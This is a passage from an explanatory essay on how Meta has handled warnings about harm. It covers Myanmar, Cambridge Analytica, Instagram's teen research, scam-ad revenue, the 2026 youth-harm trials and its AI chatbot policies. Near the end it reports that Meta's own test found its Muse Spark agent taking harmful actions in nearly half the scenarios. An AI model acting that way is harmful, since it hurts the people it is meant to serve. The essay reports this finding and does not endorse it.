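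Critics usually describe those choices as a pattern in which someone warns Meta about a harm, its executives put growth first, and the company changes course only after the public finds out. The best-documented cases fit this pattern to different degrees.

### Myanmar

Facebook spread quickly in Myanmar after mobile phones became affordable around 2014. Soldiers and Buddhist nationalists used it to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

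By then people had been warning Facebook for almost four years. Steve Stecklow reported for Reuters in 2018 that the documentary-maker Aela Callan had discussed hate speech in Myanmar with a Facebook vice-president in November 2013. In 2015 David Madden, who worked with start-ups in Myanmar, told staff at headquarters that Facebook could play the role there that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. In early 2015, only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese.

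Facebook banned Min Aung Hlaing, the commander of Myanmar's army, in August 2018, on the day UN investigators called for the prosecution of the country's top generals. By the end of the year the company had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers, and it admitted it had not done enough to stop people from using its service to incite violence.

Myanmar's army had persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook arrived, and nobody can say how many people the army would have killed without Facebook. The company's clearest failure was to keep growing in a country whose main language almost none of its reviewers could read. That looks more like neglect than a choice of profit over safety, since a hundred reviewers would have cost the company very little.

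### Cambridge Analytica

About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook in the mid-2010s. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends too, so the researcher behind the quiz obtained up to 87 million profiles. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

Facebook had announced in April 2014 that it would end access to friends' data, but gave existing apps another year. It learned of the transfer from a *Guardian* article in December 2015, removed the app and demanded that the firm delete the data. It did not tell the affected users until 2018, after newspapers reported that the firm had kept some of it. Zuckerberg then apologised for a "breach of trust".

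New Mexico sued over the affair in 2021. In September 2026 a jury decided that 26 of 29 statements by Facebook and its leaders were misleading. The statements were about privacy and how they handled hate speech and misinformation. According to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026), jurors counted one violation for each person in a statement's audience, for a total of more than 43 million violations. New Mexico has about 2.1 million residents, so jurors counted each resident about 20 times on average.

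State law allowed a penalty of more than $219 billion for that many violations, but Judge Francis Mathew cut it to $25 billion, as The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* reports. That is about $570 per violation and equals five months of Meta's 2025 profit. He also found that Facebook had promised to tell users when an app misused their data and deliberately didn't, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). Meta calls the penalty a "tax on speech" and plans to appeal. It had argued for at most $3.45 billion, saying it does not sell user data and the state had not proved that anyone was misled.

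### Teenagers on Instagram

Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving Facebook in 2021 and gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*. In a 2019 slide, the company's researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

Facebook replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It also said that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Both points are fair, and asking people what makes them unhappy is a weak way to find causes. But the company had kept the research private while its leaders defended Instagram in public. Two weeks after the first article, Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13.

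In 2020, Zuckerberg also overruled staff who wanted to keep a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, according to the states that later sued Meta. They say he cited demand for the filters and a lack of data showing harm.

### Income from scams

In November 2025 Reuters reported on documents in which Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta's software blocked an advertiser only if it was at least 95% certain of fraud. Meta charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices, partly to discourage them from advertising. If the software correctly rated 100 advertisers as 80% likely to be frauds, Meta would keep all 100 as customers, including about 80 frauds.

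In early 2025, a team that vetted advertisers had to avoid measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Meta said this was not a hard limit. It called the 10% estimate rough and too broad, and said user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 18 months.

This is the strongest evidence among the four cases that Meta puts growth first, because its staff had written down how much revenue they could give up for safety. But the documents also included targets for reducing the share of income from scams, and Meta had set those targets before Reuters reported on the documents.

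### The 2026 trials

Thousands of families, schools and states have sued Meta over harm to young users. Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the families' lawyers focused on design features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos.

| Case | Result in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley, a young woman, in Los Angeles | March: jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent | $6 million, $4.2 million of it from Meta |
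| New Mexico, child safety | March: jury finds Meta misled the public; August: judge finds a public nuisance | $375 million, then $567 million |
| State attorneys general, in Oakland | August: settlement during trial | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years |
| New Mexico, privacy | October: judge sets penalty after a September verdict | $25 billion |

Kaley, 20, said using YouTube and Instagram from a young age had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. The defence disputed the science of "social media addiction" and blamed alleged abuse by her parents, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial*. After more than 40 hours of deliberation, a majority of jurors held Meta and YouTube liable and also found malice, oppression or fraud, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. Meta said teenagers' mental health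 "cannot be linked to a single app". It appealed in July after the judge refused a new trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

In the first New Mexico case, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. They settled on 75,000, at $5,000 each. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes some of the internal evidence:

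- In June 2019, staff found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse.
- In October 2020, an employee blamed the feature that suggests new contacts for 80% of improper connections between adults and minors.
- In August 2022, staff estimated that 18.3% of teenage Instagram users showed signs of problematic use over a week, and that 7.4% were using it when most people sleep.

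Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had contributed significantly to a mental health crisis among New Mexico's teenagers. The Jerusalem Post reports that his order lasts five years and includes limits on teenagers' monthly use, tighter controls on their contact with adults, and safeguards for chatbots. But he refused to ban infinite scroll and autoplay, which the whole industry uses. He thought legislators should decide the matter and that a ban might conflict with free-speech law and Section 230 (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). Meta said it would appeal.

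The states' trial in Oakland began on 18 August and ended in a settlement eight days later. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the terms include a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. The settlement also bans cosmetic-surgery filters for minors, six years after Zuckerberg allegedly insisted on allowing them. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules, the daily limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. Texas settled separately for over $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), while Florida refused to settle and wants a trial.

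The settlement left private lawsuits open. Meta has settled several before a verdict, including one by a Kentucky school district that had asked for more than $60 million, Fortune (2026) reported. In October it settled with two teenagers, one of them after jury selection had begun. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the two payments totaled $7 million and that about 9,800 cases were pending against Meta and three other companies (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*). In November a shareholder sued Zuckerberg and other leaders, alleging that they had put profit ahead of children's safety (Berg, 2026, *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal*).

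### What the verdicts prove

A civil jury usually decides only what is more likely than not. The Los Angeles jurors found that Meta's negligence was a substantial factor in harming one woman, which allows for other causes and does not establish how Instagram affects teenagers in general. New Mexico's two juries decided whether Meta had misled people. The jury in the privacy case did not find that any resident had heard Meta's statements or been harmed by them, as Meta's lawyer pointed out in Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. The Oakland settlement does not prove deception or harm, because Meta admitted no wrongdoing. An appeals court could also overturn a verdict on legal grounds without rejecting the evidence.

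Scientists disagree about how much social media harms adolescents. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in late 2023 that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Earlier that year, the US Surgeon General had warned that features designed to hold attention could encourage excessive use. Heavy users tend to be less happy, but this may be partly because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. In an experiment led by the economist Hunt Allcott, Americans who gave up Facebook for four weeks in 2018 became slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations, but the participants were adults.

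A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. If 5% of teenagers lost a full standard deviation of well-being and the rest lost nothing, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. An expert in the New Mexico trial estimated that Instagram had about 180,000 teenage users a month in the state, and 5% of them would be 9,000 people.

The critics' argument is about how Meta treats warnings, so it doesn't depend on settling this question. Zuckerberg allegedly demanded data on the filters, which put the burden of proof on those who feared harm. The same approach would be much riskier with an AI system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

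### Do the chatbot rules fit the pattern?

Meta executives raised concerns about its AI companions. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18, and Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed. Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) quotes their messages, which New Mexico obtained for its lawsuit.

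The evidence that Meta put growth first is more mixed. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls and that GenAI's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. According to notes from a meeting that February, he wanted less restrictive rules than his staff had proposed, but his recorded reasons were choice and opposition to censorship. According to another message, he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from creating underage characters for romance. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages, and Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. The complaint mentioned earlier, that safety limits made the chatbots boring, is better evidence that he cared about engagement.

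The last step fits Meta's AI record well. Meta removed the passages allowing romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. It announced parental controls in October 2025, 19 months after the employee said such controls had been rejected, and suspended teenagers' access to AI characters shortly before the New Mexico trial opened. However, Meta's chief ethicist had approved the written rules, so they don't fit the usual story of ignored experts.

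### Reasons to expect something different

Public scandals are a biased sample of Meta's decisions. Suppose employees raise 100 serious concerns, Meta acts on 90, and journalists discover five of the ten it ignored. The public would see five failures and none of the 90 successes. Outsiders don't know the real numbers, so they can't tell from even a long list of scandals how often Meta ignores a warning.

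Meta has also acted before anyone exposed a problem. It held back one size of Llama 2 for lack of safety testing, and it began restricting access to friends' data before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The delay to its Muse agent is a weaker example, because Meta then released the agent with known faults.

Meta is now more open about some of its research. The public learned about the Instagram surveys from Haugen, but Meta itself published the finding that Muse Spark took harmful actions in nearly half the scenarios of one test. This openness may not extend to research on children. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate committee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied the allegation.

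Most of the people building Muse arrived in 2025 and had no part in the earlier scandals, though that matters less when Zuckerberg makes the decision himself. The law has changed more. Section 230 may not protect a company whose own chatbot writes the harmful words, and the EU can now fine Meta under the AI Act, which had no equivalent in Facebook's early years.

The financial incentives also depend on the product. Meta profits directly when a teenager keeps talking to a chatbot or a fraudster buys an advertisement, so its social media record is most useful for predicting how it will treat AI companions, shopping agents and advertising based on conversations. Meta earns almost nothing from someone trying to build a weapon. With dangerous models, it is tempted to skimp on testing to keep up with competitors, and scandals about Instagram are only indirect evidence of how it will respond to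 that temptation.
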